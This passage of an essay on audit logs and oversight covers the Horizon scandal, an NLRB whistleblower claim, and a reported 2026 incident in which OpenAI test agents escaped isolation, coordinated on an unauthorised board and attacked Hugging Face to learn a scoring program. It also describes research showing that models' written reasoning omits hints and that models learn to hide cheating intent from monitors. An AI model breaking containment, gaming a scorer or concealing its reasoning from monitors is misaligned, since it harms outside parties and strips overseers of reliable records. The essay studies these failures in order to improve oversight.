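Flock then made officers choose a type of offence from a menu, which gives auditors consistent categories but may give them less information than a written explanation would. It also hid some details of each force's searches from other forces, including officers' names and the plates they had looked for. Hiding some of this may be justified, since publishing a plate number could expose a victim or warn a suspect. But it also makes it harder for a reporter to notice that one officer has searched for the same car a hundred times. A regulator who received the full log in confidence could still notice this without publishing anybody's plate.

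### Horizon and the Post Office

Prosecutors in Britain used computer records to convict innocent people. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with Horizon. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010.

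Fujitsu stored a copy of the branches' transactions with a checksum, a kind of hash, and its staff told courts that this guaranteed the data's integrity. But a checksum shows only that the stored copy has not changed. If a bug had created a false shortfall, the copy would include it and the checksum would still match. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

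Richard Roll worked on Horizon's technical support at Fujitsu from 2001 to 2004. In 2015 he told the BBC's *Panorama* that engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. He repeated this under oath in 2019, in a lawsuit that 555 subpostmasters had brought against the Post Office. That December Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could have caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu could have changed a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing.

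Fujitsu's records of software errors also helped the subpostmasters win. The records had existed for years, but the Post Office resisted handing them over, and defendants who did not know about them could not ask for them by name. Roll told the court what engineers had done, and the error records supported his account. He first spoke in public 11 years after leaving Fujitsu, when many subpostmasters had already served their sentences. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

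### Missing records at the National Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis was a computer specialist at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between American employers and unions and whose files include the names of workers who have complained. In April 2025 he told Congress and the federal office that receives whistleblowers' complaints that staff of DOGE, the president's cost-cutting team, had come to the agency in March and wanted accounts with unusually wide access and no normal logging. He said that some monitoring had then stopped working and that an unusually large amount of data had left the agency's systems.

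An NLRB spokesman denied this. He said that DOGE had neither asked for nor received access to the agency's systems, and that the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

If Berulis is right, the missing entries were a sign of wrongdoing that only someone familiar with the normal ones would have noticed. An outsider with a complete log might have cleared DOGE within days if the agency is right. The dispute came down to Berulis's word against the agency's because the agency both kept the logs and investigated the complaint.

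### Reconstructing an attack by AI agents

AI agents can leave much fuller records than people do, because their messages to one another are text that a computer can save. Investigators of a human conspiracy rarely have records as complete as those left in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

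But nobody at OpenAI acted on these records in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A human employee who had received a few of the 70,000 messages might have told a manager on the first day. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging among other things that it had tested highly capable models without enough monitoring to protect the public.

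Developers can also save the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning might show why the software stopped a payment, so it appears to fill the largest gap in an ordinary log. METR examined the agents' reasoning and judged that they had attacked mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Experiments give reason to treat such reasoning with caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. A model's reasoning should have mentioned any hint that changed its answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since replaced these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

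A model's written reasoning can still help reveal misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer that wants honest records therefore has to avoid punishing models for what the records contain, much as a manager who wants staff to report problems has to avoid punishing them for doing so.

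A model's reasoning is best used as a lead, which investigators then compare with what the model did. If the agency has kept the model and the files it received, investigators can also run the same case again with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human witness. If the model stops a councillor's payment but continues it when they remove his party from the file, that is good evidence that his party was the cause, whatever reason the model gave.

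### Peterson's argument that compliance records can help a later government

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that record-keeping and other procedures that make government AI easy to check can also make it easier for a later government to abuse. Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that relies on them needs fixed criteria, standard reasons and records to decide which proposed actions may go ahead. Peterson calls the line between actions that pass and actions that trigger scrutiny the *alignment surface*. An honest government uses this line to stay within the law, but officials in a dishonest government that inherits it can learn where it is by seeing which proposals pass.

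Human officials apply rules less consistently than automated systems do and sometimes resist, so abuse depends on the cooperation of particular people. Peterson thinks an automated review that gives the same answer every time removes that dependence.

In the model, democratic checks can fail in two ways. The government can commit open abuses, which succeed with probability F₀, or it can find harmful actions that pass review. The chance of finding at least one such action is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs. Here x is how much of the government's work goes through the system, s is how standardised the review is, η is how easily officials can exploit it, and μ₀ covers weaknesses unrelated to standardisation. The chance that the government succeeds in at least one of these ways is 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

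More standardisation lowers F₀ by making open abuse easier to detect, but it also raises μ. The table shows how these effects might combine under assumptions chosen only for illustration, with F₀ = 0.5(1 − s)², ηx = 0.3 and μ₀ = 0.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | A harmful action passes review | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 7% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 14% | 25% |
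| 0.75 | 3% | 20% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 26% | 26% |

The first steps greatly reduce the danger because they stop the crudest abuses. After about 0.7, further standardisation does more harm than good.

The paper makes a mathematical argument and has no data on real governments. Its conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, especially that standardisation helps dishonest insiders by a steady amount while its benefits shrink. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit, and that the danger could then disappear.

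The FBI's experience fits the first half of the argument, since written reasons and approvals came before a steep fall in improper searches. The second half has little evidence yet. The FBI has developed a tool called Query Assistant that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before anyone runs it, explains the rating, and compares the search with past violations. An honest agent could use it to avoid a mistake, but it also gives the kind of immediate and consistent feedback that Peterson worries about. Nobody has reported that officials have misused it.

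Peterson's argument is compatible with audit logs, because in his model better records always reduce the danger. In an appendix he separates these records, which help overseers, from standard criteria, which help insiders. He would limit how many proposals political leaders can put through review, keep the reviewers separate from the officials who carry out policy, and make harmful decisions quicker to reverse. A log of rejected proposals would also help, because an overseer could see that a department had submitted a dozen versions of the same plan.

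Keeping the criteria secret would be riskier than publishing them, because outsiders could not spot a mistake like the one in Michigan's logic trees. Governments can publish the rules that affect citizens and still restrict the detailed feedback that officials receive on draft decisions.

### Custody, a reader and the power to act

A log can do part of a witness's job when someone independent holds a copy, someone with a motive reads it, and that person can act on it or tell somebody who can. The Justice Department's lawyers met these conditions fairly well for the FBI searches they could see, because they worked outside the FBI and reported to a court that could demand changes. Horizon did not meet the first condition, because defendants depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for the evidence that could have cleared them. OpenAI had the records and the power to stop its agents, but did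 not read the records soon enough.

To catch a case like the minister's list, a legislature could require the benefits office to send its log to an ombudsman every night. The ombudsman would need enough staff to read it, access to the files behind the entries, and authority to restore payments while he investigated. The minister should not be able to dismiss him or cut his budget. The ombudsman could receive an alert whenever one user account stopped more than a hundred payments in a day. He could then discover the list before the claimants missed their first payment, which would be faster than anyone managed in Robodebt.

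The ombudsman would be less likely to catch a small abuse. Suppose the office stops a million payments a year and he checks 500 of them at random. If 6,000 of the stopped payments were going to the minister's opponents, he has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. If only six were, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and even then he might not recognise the name, whereas a clerk who handled the file might recognise it at once.
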